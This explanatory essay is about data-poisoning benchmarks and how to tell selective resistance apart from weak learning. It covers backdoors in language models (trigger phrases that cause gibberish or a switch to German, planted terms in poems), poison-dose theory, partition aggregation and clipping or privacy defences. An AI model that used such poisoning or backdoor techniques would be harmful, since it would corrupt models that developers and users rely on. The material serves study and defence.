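# Measuring resistance to data poisoning separately from a reduced ability to learn

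## What a poisoning benchmark measures, and how a poor learner can score well

Data poisoning means putting harmful, false or misleading examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants, or worse than it should. Attackers can do this because developers scrape web pages, collect what users upload and download ready-made datasets from strangers, usually in amounts that nobody can read through. An attacker who gets examples into one of these sources can influence the finished model without needing access to the model itself.

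In benchmarks that compare models and defences, researchers train each system on data that contains a known amount of poison, then count how often the planted behaviour appears. A lower count earns a better score. But a system that learns little from any data also learns little from the poison, so it scores about the same as a system that learns well and resists the poison.

### The main kinds of poisoning

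The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model useless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this availability poisoning, and the classic target is an email spam filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a filter called SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. An attacker can do this by filling spam with words from ordinary correspondence, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, so it becomes more likely to flag legitimate mail.

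Other attackers want the model to get one particular input wrong. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's training data so that the lender's model approves the applicant's loan. The lender may notice nothing unusual in its decisions about other applicants.

Subgroup attacks, which Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, fall between these two. Suppose someone adds mislabelled photographs of older men to a face classifier's training set. The classifier then makes more errors on older men, including men whose pictures the attacker has never seen, while its accuracy on other people stays about the same.

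A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. One of the backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Unlike the loan applicant, a backdoor attacker has to poison the data and later put the trigger in the finished model's input.

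Some attacks on language models need no separate trigger because the task itself acts as one. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) plants examples that lead a model to insert a term, such as a country's name, into every poem it writes but not into its other outputs.

Jagielski and colleagues describe poisoning attacks by two sets of inputs: those on which the attacker wants the model to go wrong, and those on which it should behave as before. When the attack is meant to make a spam filter useless, the second set is empty. For a backdoor, the two sets can contain the same pictures or prompts, with the trigger in the first set and without it in the second. Most poisoning experiments therefore report a number for each set.

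### What the experimenters count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker tried to teach. Souly and colleagues also test a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. For that backdoor, ASR is the share of prompts containing the trigger for which the model switches language.

Clean accuracy usually means accuracy on ordinary test inputs that nobody has tampered with. In the German experiment, however, Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of outputs produced without the trigger in which the model does not switch language. A model that learned nothing during the poisoned training would score very well on that measure. A high score shows that the backdoor stays hidden, which is what an attacker cares about, but it is not evidence that the model learned anything useful. Even accuracy in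 the usual sense is a weak guide to what a language model learned during the poisoned training, because developers mostly start from a model that has already been trained at length, and much of its accuracy may come from that earlier training.

The poison dose is how much poison the learner sees, and it takes several numbers to state. In the standard set-up of Sun and colleagues, training makes up to six passes over ten poisoned examples and 1,000 harmless ones. The poison is therefore about 1% of the data, and the learner sees poisoned examples up to sixty times. The percentage alone can be very misleading. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues use make up 0.0035% of the training text of a model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) but 0.00016% for a model with 13 billion, a more than twentyfold difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues find that an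 attack's success on image classifiers can depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage is fixed, and conclude that comparisons by percentage are invalid.

Uptake is how often a behaviour appears after training minus how often it appeared before. The subtraction matters when the starting rate isn't zero. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the original model already gave answers that counted as misaligned 4.8% of the time, so a rate of 4.8% after training would mean no uptake. Sun and colleagues include poison that puts animals into poems, and some poems would mention animals without it.

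Learning capacity is how much and how fast a learner learns from a given set of harmless examples under a stated training procedure. The definition includes the procedure because settings such as the learning rate affect the result. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model, so a model with a lower rate usually learns less in a short run. It also affects poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares pairs of models that differ only in learning rate, and every successful attack was on the model with the higher rate.

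### A model that learns nothing

If a model is not trained on the poisoned data, its rate of the planted behaviour does not change, so uptake is exactly zero for any poison at any dose. No defence can score better than this, and skipping training requires no compute.

A predictor that ignores its training data is also immune to poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), a mathematical treatment of how much poison a task can tolerate, excludes such predictors by considering only what it calls plausible learners. Suppose a training set labels cats 0 and dogs 1, and a learner gives a certain cat picture the label 0 with 70% probability. If the two labels are swapped throughout the training set, a plausible learner must give the same picture the label 1 with 70% probability, because it learned the association from the data. A program that always outputs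 0 fails this condition, and the paper uses it as an example of what to exclude. Without the exclusion, a general limit on tolerable poison would be false, because the program is correct on any picture whose right label is 0, no matter how much poison is added to the training set.

Benchmarks for trained models don't require a model to have learned anything unless their designers add that requirement. A designer can check whether it is missing by scoring a no-learning baseline (an untrained model, or a predictor that ignores its data) in the same way as any other entry. If the baseline gets the top score, a good score on that benchmark is not evidence that a model distinguished harmful examples from useful ones.

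Raw ASR can also overstate the effect of poisoning. If the attacker wants every picture with a trigger labelled 0, a program that always outputs 0 has an ASR of 100%, though the poison taught it nothing. Uptake is correctly zero in that case, but the program is still useless. Measuring attacks on overall accuracy raises the same problem, because the natural measure is the accuracy lost to poisoning, and a classifier that guesses at random loses none.

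### Where a low score can come from

A buyer presumably wants selective resistance, which means taking up less of the poison than of comparable harmless material at the same dose. An invented case shows how much this can differ from a low ASR. A firm trains three language models to answer customers' letters. Ten training examples teach the habit of ending with a case number, and ten more, planted by an attacker, teach the habit of recommending a certain investment fund. None of the models did either before training, and the firm tests them after three passes over the data.

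| Model | Recommends the fund | Gives the case number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 12% | 12% |
| C | 12% | 70% |

B and C have the same ASR and the same uptake of the poison, but only C shows selective resistance. This difference appears only in the right-hand column.

B's figures could arise in more than one way. A simple learning curve models uptake after *t* passes as *C* × (1 − e^(−*kt*)), where *C* is the ceiling that uptake approaches and *k* is the pace of the approach. Real curves are often less smooth, and some stay flat for a while before they rise, but the formula separates the ceiling from the pace, which a single test does not. Model A has a ceiling of 90% and a pace of 0.5, so its uptake after three passes is 70%.

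B may have a low ceiling. If *C* is 16% and B learns at A's pace, its uptake is 12% after three passes and 16% after thirty. Such a learner acquires little from any data, however long it trains. The model may be too small for the task, or a defence may limit how much it can learn. Granziol (2026) proves in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* that, for a simplified model of neural networks, a penalty that weakens backdoors also reduces the capacity to fit data.

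B may instead be slow. If it has A's ceiling of 90% but learns at a tenth of the pace, its uptake is again about 12% after three passes, but reaches 70% after thirty. In that case B can pick up the poison as thoroughly as A does, and the firm tested it too early. The length of training usually affects such comparisons. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), attack success and ordinary benchmark scores both rose with more passes over the data.

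A model can also learn the planted behaviour and still have a low ASR, because the grader, usually a program, may miss the behaviour in the model's outputs. Sun and colleagues grade by matching words. If the planted word is "Guatemala", a poem counts as clean if it misspells the word as "Guatamala" or describes the country without naming it. Graders can more easily miss behaviours that take skill. A weak model might learn to insert security holes into the programs it writes, but if those programs do not run, a grader that runs them would find no working hole. Producing gibberish takes no skill, so a weak model can do it as convincingly as a strong one.

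A model may not gain the skill a backdoor requires until later in training. Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish backdoor for their main experiments partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from raw text. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model follow harmful instructions, can often be measured only after further training for the task. For these, a low ASR during pretraining would reflect what the model cannot yet do, and would be poor evidence about what the poison has taught it.

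These causes can of course occur together, and a small, cautiously trained model with a strict grader may well have all of them.

### What the difference costs

Suppose the firm chooses B for its low ASR, and B is the kind that learns slowly. After three passes it hardly ever gives a case number, so the firm keeps training. By the thirtieth pass it gives case numbers but also recommends the fund, so it was protected only while it was useless. Someone else may also take over the model and train it further on data from the same tainted source. Or the attacker may plant more copies of the poison, which has much the same effect as further training on a learner that only needs more exposure.

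If B has a low ceiling, the protection is more durable. So is the loss, since the firm never gets its case numbers either.

In both cases the firm could have matched B's score by training A less. By the formula above, A scores 12% on both habits about a third of the way through its first pass. On this test, then, a defence that turns A into B achieves nothing that stopping training early would not achieve for less money. A defence that turns A into C may be very useful, even if it needs some extra computing or somewhat reduces accuracy elsewhere. A benchmark that reports only ASR gives both defences the same score, so distinguishing them requires control runs with harmless material.

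Low uptake still has value. If a training run produces a model that has not taken up the poison, users of that particular model are safe from the planted behaviour, whatever the reason. A firm that is content with what the model can already do and will never train it again may sensibly prefer B to A. If the data has little to teach, not training the model on it is a good defence. But this protection depends on uptake actually being low. If the model learned the behaviour and the grader missed it, a customer may still follow a letter's advice to buy the fund, even if the letter misspells the fund's name.

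## Why a learner that needs few examples can be poisoned with few

Long before anyone benchmarked defences against poisoning, statisticians found that a learner can look robust because it ignores its data. They wanted to measure how much bad data an estimate can withstand, but an estimate that never changes got the top score on the obvious measure. They exclude such an estimate with a condition that has a close counterpart in the theory of data poisoning.

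### The breakdown point

An estimator is a rule that turns a set of data into a number, such as the average. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to move the estimate as far as they like. Suppose five people report commutes of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes. The mean is 30, but if the last person reports a million minutes, it rises to about 200,000. One false answer is enough in a sample of any size, so the breakdown point of the mean is 1/*n* for *n* answers. The median is also 30, and it stays between 20 and 40 even if any two of the five answer falsely. Three false answers are needed to move it without limit, and in large samples its breakdown point is one half.

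An estimator that always gives 30 has a higher breakdown point than both. No alteration to the data changes its output, so its breakdown point is 1, the highest possible. Oja (2005) calls such an estimator "stupid" in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

Statisticians exclude the constant estimate by requiring equivariance, which means that when all the data shift in a systematic way, the estimate must shift to match. If everyone's commute gets ten minutes longer, an equivariant estimate of the typical commute rises by ten minutes. The mean and the median are equivariant, but a constant is not. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove that no equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above one half, apart from rounding in small samples.

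Oja gives a short version of the argument, which starts with an even number of answers and two altered copies of them. In the first copy, every answer in the first half is raised by a million minutes. In the second, every answer in the second half is lowered by a million minutes. Each answer in the first copy is then exactly a million minutes higher than the same answer in the second, so an equivariant estimator must give results a million minutes apart. At least one result is therefore half a million minutes or more from the original estimate, though each copy alters only half the answers.

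Without equivariance, the limit no longer applies, even to reasonable estimators. Davies and Gather construct one that finds the slope of a line by least squares but limits the result to between −*n* and *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. The estimate approaches the right slope as data accumulate, and its breakdown point is 1 because bad data can't push it outside that range. But with 1,000 data points, a single bad value could move the estimate to 1,000, so an estimator with a perfect breakdown point can still make very large errors.

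Oja also lists definitions under which a constant estimator counts as broken from the start, because its value does not depend on the good data. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, object that such definitions do not account for the size of the error. They imagine a law that makes German insurers use a life expectancy of 75 for every man. This would affect the insurers, but a figure of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from the truth. The objection seems fair, but 75 is close to the truth only because whoever chose it already knew roughly how long men live.

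### How much poison a task can tolerate

Wang and colleagues count a learner as plausible only if swapping labels in its training set swaps its predictions in the same way, though the exact form of this condition varies with the task. For plausible learners, they propose the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which holds that if the most data-efficient one needs at least *n* clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than the order of *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*.

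The conjecture concerns one test input at a time, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, a handwritten 8 is usually harder to recognise than a 1. Getting an input right means answering correctly with some fixed probability. The attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove examples. The conjecture is that, against any plausible learner, such an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess by making, on average, at most a constant times *N*/*n* changes. The intuition is that if *N*/*n* of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of *n* contains one of them on average, so a sample large enough to learn from isn't reliably clean.

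Wang and colleagues prove this for three kinds of task and conjecture it for the rest. In the easiest task, the learner can already sort inputs into *k* groups and only has to find out which label goes with which group. This takes at least on the order of *k* clean examples, and an attacker who poisons about one example in *k* defeats any plausible learner. In the hardest, there are *m* inputs whose labels are unrelated to one another, and the same two results hold with *m* in place of *k*. With 1,000 inputs and 50,000 training examples, each input appears about 50 times, so an attacker who controls the 50 examples of one input can choose the label the learner gives it.

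The other proof covers classes whose members form round clouds of equal spread around different centres. When an input is almost as close to a neighbouring class's centre as to its own, the learner needs more clean examples to classify it correctly and can be made to misclassify it with less poisoned data.

A defence called deep partition aggregation comes close to the conjectured limit. It works as follows:

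1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so inserting or removing one example does not move any other.
2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. The models vote on each test input.

Inserting or removing an example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most two, so an attacker must change at least *L*/2 votes to overcome a lead of *L*. With *n* examples in each part, there are *N*/*n* models. If the winner leads by a fixed share *d* of the votes, the lead is *d* × *N*/*n*, and the defence tolerates about *d* × *N*/(2*n*) inserted or removed examples. This number grows in proportion to *N*/*n*, as the conjectured limit does.

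If *N* = 50,000 and a learner needs 1,000 examples to be reasonably accurate, there are 50 models. If 40 of them label a picture a cat and ten label it a dog, "cat" still wins by 26 to 24 after 14 votes are changed, and a fifteenth change makes a tie. If a better learner needs only 200 examples, there are 250 models. With the same proportions, the vote is 200 to 50, and "cat" still wins after 74 changes. For comparison, *N*/*n* is 50 in the first case and 250 in the second, though the conjecture does not specify what constant to multiply these by.

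The *n* in the conjecture's limit refers to the best learner for the task, so choosing a slower one does not raise the limit and only gives up some of the robustness that the task allows. A more data-efficient learner can be trained on smaller parts of the data, which gives more voters and a higher tolerance.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and found that voting models that learned more from each example gave more protection. They trained these models on altered copies of the pictures, a technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the models matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with half the data, and the vote provably tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples. On GTSRB, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many. The paper credits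 the augmentation, but the improved models also trained for at least three times as many passes, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the gain.

### Room for a second rule

In that experiment, clean and poisoned examples push the model toward different answers to the same question. A backdoor attacker can often avoid this conflict by choosing a trigger that never occurs in clean data.

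In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when this works. They consider tasks with two classes of similar size, where some rule available to the learner classifies all genuine data correctly. The attacker adds a trigger to examples of one class and labels them as the other. The trigger must not change an example's true class. The learner picks whichever rule makes the fewest errors on the training set, including the poisoned examples.

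Their central quantity, memorization capacity, is the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the learner's rules can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the true rule on genuine data. For example, a spam filter might give each of 10,000 words a weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. If genuine mail uses only 9,000 of the words, the filter can give the other 1,000 any weights without affecting how it classifies genuine mail, so its memorization capacity is at least 1,000. An attacker can add one of the unused words to some spam and label those messages as legitimate, so that the filter learns to treat the word as a strong sign of legitimate mail.

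Manoj and Blum measure this capacity by counting only groups of inputs that the attacker's available triggers can produce. They prove that in their setting, a backdoor that meets their definition of success exists if and only if the capacity is at least one. A capacity of *k* allows *k* backdoors at once. For linear rules with enough spare dimensions, a random trigger works with high probability, so the attacker may not need to know which words are unused.

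On the order of (*V* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε* poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor. Here *V* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is, *ε* is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker accepts failure, and *δ* is the chance that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples that is enough to learn the honest task has the same form. If a set of rules can learn from few examples and has any spare capacity, it can therefore also be backdoored with few.

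The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the attack works however many the learner collects, and the poison can be an arbitrarily small share of the data. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, although their language models are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions.

It also seems to conflict with partition aggregation, whose tolerance grows with *N*. The results differ because Manoj and Blum's learner fits every training example it can, including the poisoned ones. Partition aggregation takes a vote among models, and most of them may not have been trained on any poisoned examples, so they can outvote the ones that were.

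A learner can have zero memorization capacity whether or not it has anything to learn. If the true rule is the only one available to it, it has no spare capacity, but it also has nothing left to learn. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the learner has to find a straight boundary between two classes, and genuine data appear in every part of the space. Any boundary other than the true one misclassifies some genuine data, which leaves no room for a second rule. This learner resists backdoors and still learns its task, so resistance does not have to come from weak learning. However, few real systems are likely to be in that position. Neural networks can fit random labels, so they presumably have a lot of spare capacity.

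### Rare groups and planted ones

One defence is to ignore anything that only a few examples support, but this can make the learner perform worse. According to Vitaly Feldman's long-tail theory, as Manoj and Blum summarise it, atypical examples make up a large part of real data, so a learner has to memorize rare examples to do well on new ones.

Suppose an app that identifies mushrooms is trained on 50,000 photographs. Half of all photographs, in training and in use, show common kinds, and the other half are spread evenly over 25,000 rare kinds. Each rare kind then accounts for one photograph in 50,000, so it appears in the training set once on average. About 37% of the rare kinds appear exactly once, and those kinds make up about 18% of future photographs. A learner that ignores single examples gives up what it could have learned about those kinds. It cannot tell from a lone photograph whether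 that kind will appear again, but Feldman argues that if the tail of rare kinds is long enough, the learner will be more accurate if it assumes that it will.

But the same readiness to learn helps an attacker. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a mushroom with a pale ring on its stem, so the training set contains about five, all labelled "edible". The training data would be the same whether the mushroom is a harmless local variety with correct labels or a deadly one whose labels someone has changed.

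A learner with only these data has to behave the same in both cases. If it answers "edible" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second, so its average over the two is one half for any *p*. A learner that follows five examples does well in the first case, and one that ignores them and defaults to "deadly" does well in the second. The learner that ignores the examples therefore gets a perfect score on a poisoning benchmark that contains only the second case.

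Wang and colleagues prove a general version, in which *D* is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities in two possible worlds. An attacker who alters *D* × *N* examples on average can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. For the ringed mushrooms, *D* is 1/10,000, so an average of five alterations is enough. They also show that even with clean data, a test that separates the two worlds with an advantage of 50 percentage points needs at least 5,000 examples. Dividing *N*, here 50,000, by 5,000 gives ten, which is the same order of magnitude as the attacker's five.

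Partition aggregation has the same problem. If 50 models divide the training set between them, at most five train on a ringed mushroom, and the others can outvote them. This protects users when the five labels are false, but it also discards the labels when they are true.

Statisticians have found the same ambiguity in much simpler data. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, simulates a sample in which 80% of the values spread widely around 0 and 20% sit close together near 5. Some estimators place the centre in the tight cluster. By the usual definition they have broken down, because moving the cluster moves the estimate with it. Tyler doubts that their answer is meaningless, since a compact minority may be what the researcher is looking for, as in computer vision.

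### What a cut-off gains and loses

A learner can limit how much an unusual example counts, rather than fully accepting or ignoring it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) works out the best limit for a simplified learner whose clean data have heavy tails, so rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. The learner truncates each example's contribution at a cut-off *τ*. A higher cut-off keeps more of the rare signal but also lets in more poison. The attacker in the paper's model takes full advantage of this by scaling the false labels up with the cut-off.

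When clean data are plentiful, the error from lost signal shrinks as 1/*τ*^(*q*−1), where a lower *q* means heavier tails. The error from poison grows as *ετ*, where *ε* is now the poison rate, and the overall damage is proportional to the square of the two errors added together. With *q* = 2, a poison rate of 1% and all constants set to one for illustration, the errors are:

| Cut-off | Error from lost signal | Error from poison | Sum |
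|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Cut-offs of 2 and 50 cause equal damage, nearly seven times as much as a cut-off of 10. A score that counts only poison would rank 2 above 10. The best cut-off also depends on the poisoning rate. At 0.01% the best cut-off would be 100, so a learner tuned for heavy poisoning would discard signal it could safely have kept.

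Poisoning does more damage when clean data are scarce, because one poisoned example can outweigh the few clean examples that contain a given feature. With *q* = 2 and the best possible cut-off, reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 when clean data are plentiful, but only by a factor of 10 when they are scarce.

Halder and colleagues also trained real language models, with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters, on web text. They inserted sequences in which a fixed trigger precedes either gibberish or French. They did not count how often the trigger worked. Their measure is how much worse the poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text:

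Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%. The two models have the same architecture, training schedule and total amount of training text.

Δ is a much better measure than raw accuracy because comparison with the matched clean model removes whatever weakness the model would have had without the poison. But like lost accuracy, Δ is zero for a model that learns nothing, so anyone using it to compare learners should report the clean perplexity next to it. Both models also train on the same amount of text, so the poisoned one gets less clean text, and part of Δ may come from that shortfall.

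Δ roughly follows *Cε*^*a*, and at the end of the planned training both *C* and *a* rise with model size. A higher *C* increases the damage, but a higher *a* makes it shrink faster as poison gets rarer, so larger models aren't necessarily damaged more. For example, if a small model had *C* = 1 and *a* = 0.8, and a large one had *C* = 2 and *a* = 1.2 (invented values), the large model would be damaged more above a poison rate of about 18% and less below it.

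The largest model also trained for longer than the smallest, on 39.9 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) compared with 8.7 billion. The larger figure is about twice what the paper's formula for the training budget gives. Both *C* and *a* drift during training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as a cut-off in language models. A longer run would pick up weak clean signals that a short one misses, but the influence of the poison would also build up. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs to be established. If it is right, stopping early works like a low cut-off, limiting how much poison the model takes up but also losing rare, genuine signal.

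### Information that could separate them

The mushroom app cannot do better by counting its examples more carefully. It needs to know something else about them.

Knowing where the photographs came from might help. Five labels from five experienced botanists deserve more trust than five from an account opened last week. But an attacker can open five accounts or steal a botanist's, so this information is useful only to the extent that it is hard to fake.

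A developer can also check whether the examples are consistent with what they know about the task. One of Manoj and Blum's theorems assumes that a gap of known width separates the two genuine classes and that the trigger cannot move an input further than that width. Once the training set contains enough poison, no rule that leaves this gap between the classes fits all the examples. This reveals that the set is contaminated, but not which examples to remove.

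Knowing which triggers are possible helps more. A learner can then look for a rule that gives the right answer under each one, a method called adversarial training. Manoj and Blum show that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, such a learner either produces a classifier that resists backdoors or correctly rejects the training set as corrupted. In their trials on handwritten digits, the rule became harder to fit as the share of poisoned examples rose. They warn that the computation may be intractable in some settings, and a developer may be unable to list every possible trigger.

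Under similar assumptions, they also prove that a method for learning a backdoor-resistant classifier can be turned into a method for filtering the poison out of the training set, and vice versa, as long as poison makes up no more than a modest share of the data. A defence in their setting is therefore unlikely to be selective unless it can, at least indirectly, pick out poisoned examples.

Prior knowledge can even remove the limit of one half. Davies and Gather point out that an estimator can reach a breakdown point of 1 if the statistician knows the range in which the answer must lie. In the commuting survey, the statistician can discard an answer of a million minutes a day without looking at the others, because it is impossible. But if the assumed range excludes the true value, the rule will discard correct answers no matter how many people give them.

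The app's developer might reasonably decide to call every ringed mushroom deadly until an expert has looked at one, because missing a meal is much less harmful than being poisoned. But that is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and the app would treat five honest photographs the same way as dishonest ones.

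## Defences that limit each example's influence, and the useful learning they cost

Most developers don't know which of their training examples are in doubt, so they can't make a special rule for ringed mushrooms. They can instead limit how far any unusual example changes the model. Common methods are clipping gradients, adding noise, stopping training early and removing examples that look suspicious. Each can prevent a classifier from learning from poisoned examples, but can also prevent it from learning from rare, honest ones.

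### How clipping and noise work

A classifier learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes each one's gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. It averages the gradients, multiplies the result by the learning rate and moves the parameters by that amount. Examples the model gets badly wrong have longer gradients than those it already gets right.

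Poisoned examples often contradict what the model has learned, so their gradients tend to be long. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* for a model that sorts shoppers into types by what they buy. During one successful attack, the poisoned example's gradient averaged about 7.5 times the length of a clean one's.

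Gradient clipping shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a maximum length, *C*, to *C* and keeps its direction. With *C* = 1, a mislabelled picture whose gradient has length 7 has a seventh of the influence it would otherwise have. But a picture of a rare mushroom that the model hasn't learned yet may also have a gradient of length 7, and clipping shortens it by the same factor. Clipping also doesn't limit the combined influence of a group, so ten poisoned copies can still contribute ten times *C*, as can ten unpoisoned photographs of one species.

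A very low *C* slows all learning. Once nearly every gradient is longer than *C*, halving *C* halves every step, which in ordinary gradient descent has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

Defences usually combine noise with clipping, in differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). DP-SGD clips each gradient and then adds random numbers, so that the finished model reveals little about whether a particular example was in the data. Formally, differential privacy requires that if two training sets differ in one example, the probability of any given training result differs between them by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. A smaller *ε* means more privacy and needs more noise. At *ε* = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 for one changed example and about 12 for five, because the factors multiply.

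People have proposed defending against data poisoning by training models so that they hardly depend on any one example. This limits the effect of each poisoned example, but it limits the effect of each honest example too.

### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, require two things of a defence: it should reduce the effect of the attack, and it should not make the model worse at anything else. They measure both against an undefended model. For the effect of the attack, they use a ratio:

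vulnerability = (defended loss with poison − undefended loss without poison) ÷ (undefended loss with poison − undefended loss without poison)

In the experiments, the loss is the cross-entropy on the input under attack, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. A defence scores 0 if it brings the loss back to that of an undefended model trained on clean data, 1 if it makes no difference, and more than 1 if it makes the loss higher than it would be without the defence.

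They call the damage to everything else friendly fire:

friendly fire = probability that (defended loss − undefended loss) > *T*

Here both models train on the same data, which may be clean or poisoned, and *T* is how much extra loss the researcher is willing to overlook. The researcher also chooses which inputs to measure the loss on. Oprea and Jagielski describe a defence that ignores training examples with a high loss. The model's overall accuracy might hardly change, while it does badly on kinds of input with few training examples.

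Their main experiment uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They attack a test image by replacing five training images with mislabelled copies of it. They attack one image at a time and repeat the training 100 times, because private training is random. The number of target images is given as 100 in the main text and 20 in the appendix. They add noise through objective perturbation, which puts a random term into the function that training minimises. As *ε* grows, this method turns into ordinary training, so any difference between the two comes from the privacy.

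They then test clipping without any noise, repeating the training 25 times. The results for both defences were:

| Defence | Accuracy | Median vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, *ε* = 2 | 0.972 | 9.23 |
| Noise, *ε* = 1 | 0.949 | 16.52 |
| Noise, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.914 | 27.28 |
| Clipping, *C* = 0.4 | 0.953 | 0.94 |
| Clipping, *C* = 0.2 | 0.947 | 0.24 |
| Clipping, *C* = 0.1 | 0.930 | 1.95 |
| Clipping, *C* = 0.05 | 0.880 | 5.67 |

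More noise made the model less accurate and more vulnerable, and it increased friendly fire. Noise alone raised the median target's loss by more than 0.1 in 19% of training runs at *ε* = 2 and in 37% at *ε* = 0.5.

Clipping works best at a middle value, much like the cut-off that Halder and colleagues analysed. At *C* = 0.2, the median target was nearly as safe as with clean data, and accuracy fell by only one percentage point, from 0.957. But the benefit was uneven, as clipping at 0.2 did better than using no defence in 60% of cases, and a quarter of the targets had a vulnerability of 2.08 or more. At *C* = 0.05, the model was less accurate and more vulnerable than an undefended one. Training was probably too slow at this value, though only a comparison with an undefended model whose training was also slowed could confirm this.

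The numerator of the 27.28 vulnerability ratio contains both the loss that noise would have caused on the target anyway and any loss the poison added. The denominator contains only the harm to an undefended model, which may be very small with five copies among about 11,500 training images, and a very small denominator makes the ratio large. The ratio therefore does not mean that the poison was 27 times as effective against the private model. Since noise often raised the loss even on clean data, at least part of the 27.28 must come from weaker learning, but the published figures do not show how much.

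The table's two halves also have different reference models. The undefended model had an accuracy of 1.0 in the noise experiment and 0.957 in the clipping experiment, so comparing each figure with 1 is safer than comparing 27.28 with 0.24.

Oprea and Jagielski deliberately include the loss from noise. They argue that if the model misreads a digit, it doesn't matter whether poison or privacy noise caused the error. That is reasonable for someone who has to use the model, but testing whether the learner resists poison selectively also requires the defended model's loss on clean data, to separate the two causes.

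For each of 100 targets, Oprea and Jagielski compared the error that poison caused in an undefended model with the share of 250 private models that classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on a small artificial dataset and −0.83 on MNIST, where they used a logarithmic scale for the poisoning error. The private models were thus least accurate on the inputs that were easiest to poison. This is probably because few other training examples support the right answer for those inputs, so a few false labels can outweigh those examples and a little noise can hide them. If so, noise reduces accuracy most on the same rare inputs that most need protection from poison.

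### The choice of reference

An earlier paper had reached a more favourable view of differential privacy by making a different comparison. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, define an attack cost *J*, which measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make it small. They prove that if the cost is never negative and the attacker changes at most *k* examples, then

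*J*(poisoned data) ≥ *e*^(−*kε*) × *J*(clean data)

With *ε* = 0.1, an attacker has to change at least seven examples to halve the cost and at least 24 to reduce it to a tenth. The protection therefore weakens quickly as the attacker changes more examples, and Ma and colleagues confirm this with their own attacks. In one, the attacker tries to push a private model towards chosen parameters by altering points in a set of 317. The cost was 3.43 when the attacker could alter ten points and 1.20 when all of them could be altered. Attacks also became easier as *ε* rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

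Oprea and Jagielski criticise the bound for comparing private models only with each other. It limits the difference between a private model trained on poisoned data and one trained on clean data, but it does not compare either with the ordinary model a developer would otherwise use. The two private models can be almost identical and both be worse than a poisoned ordinary model. In the extreme case, *ε* = 0, the learner ignores its data and gets a perfect score, like the constant estimator.

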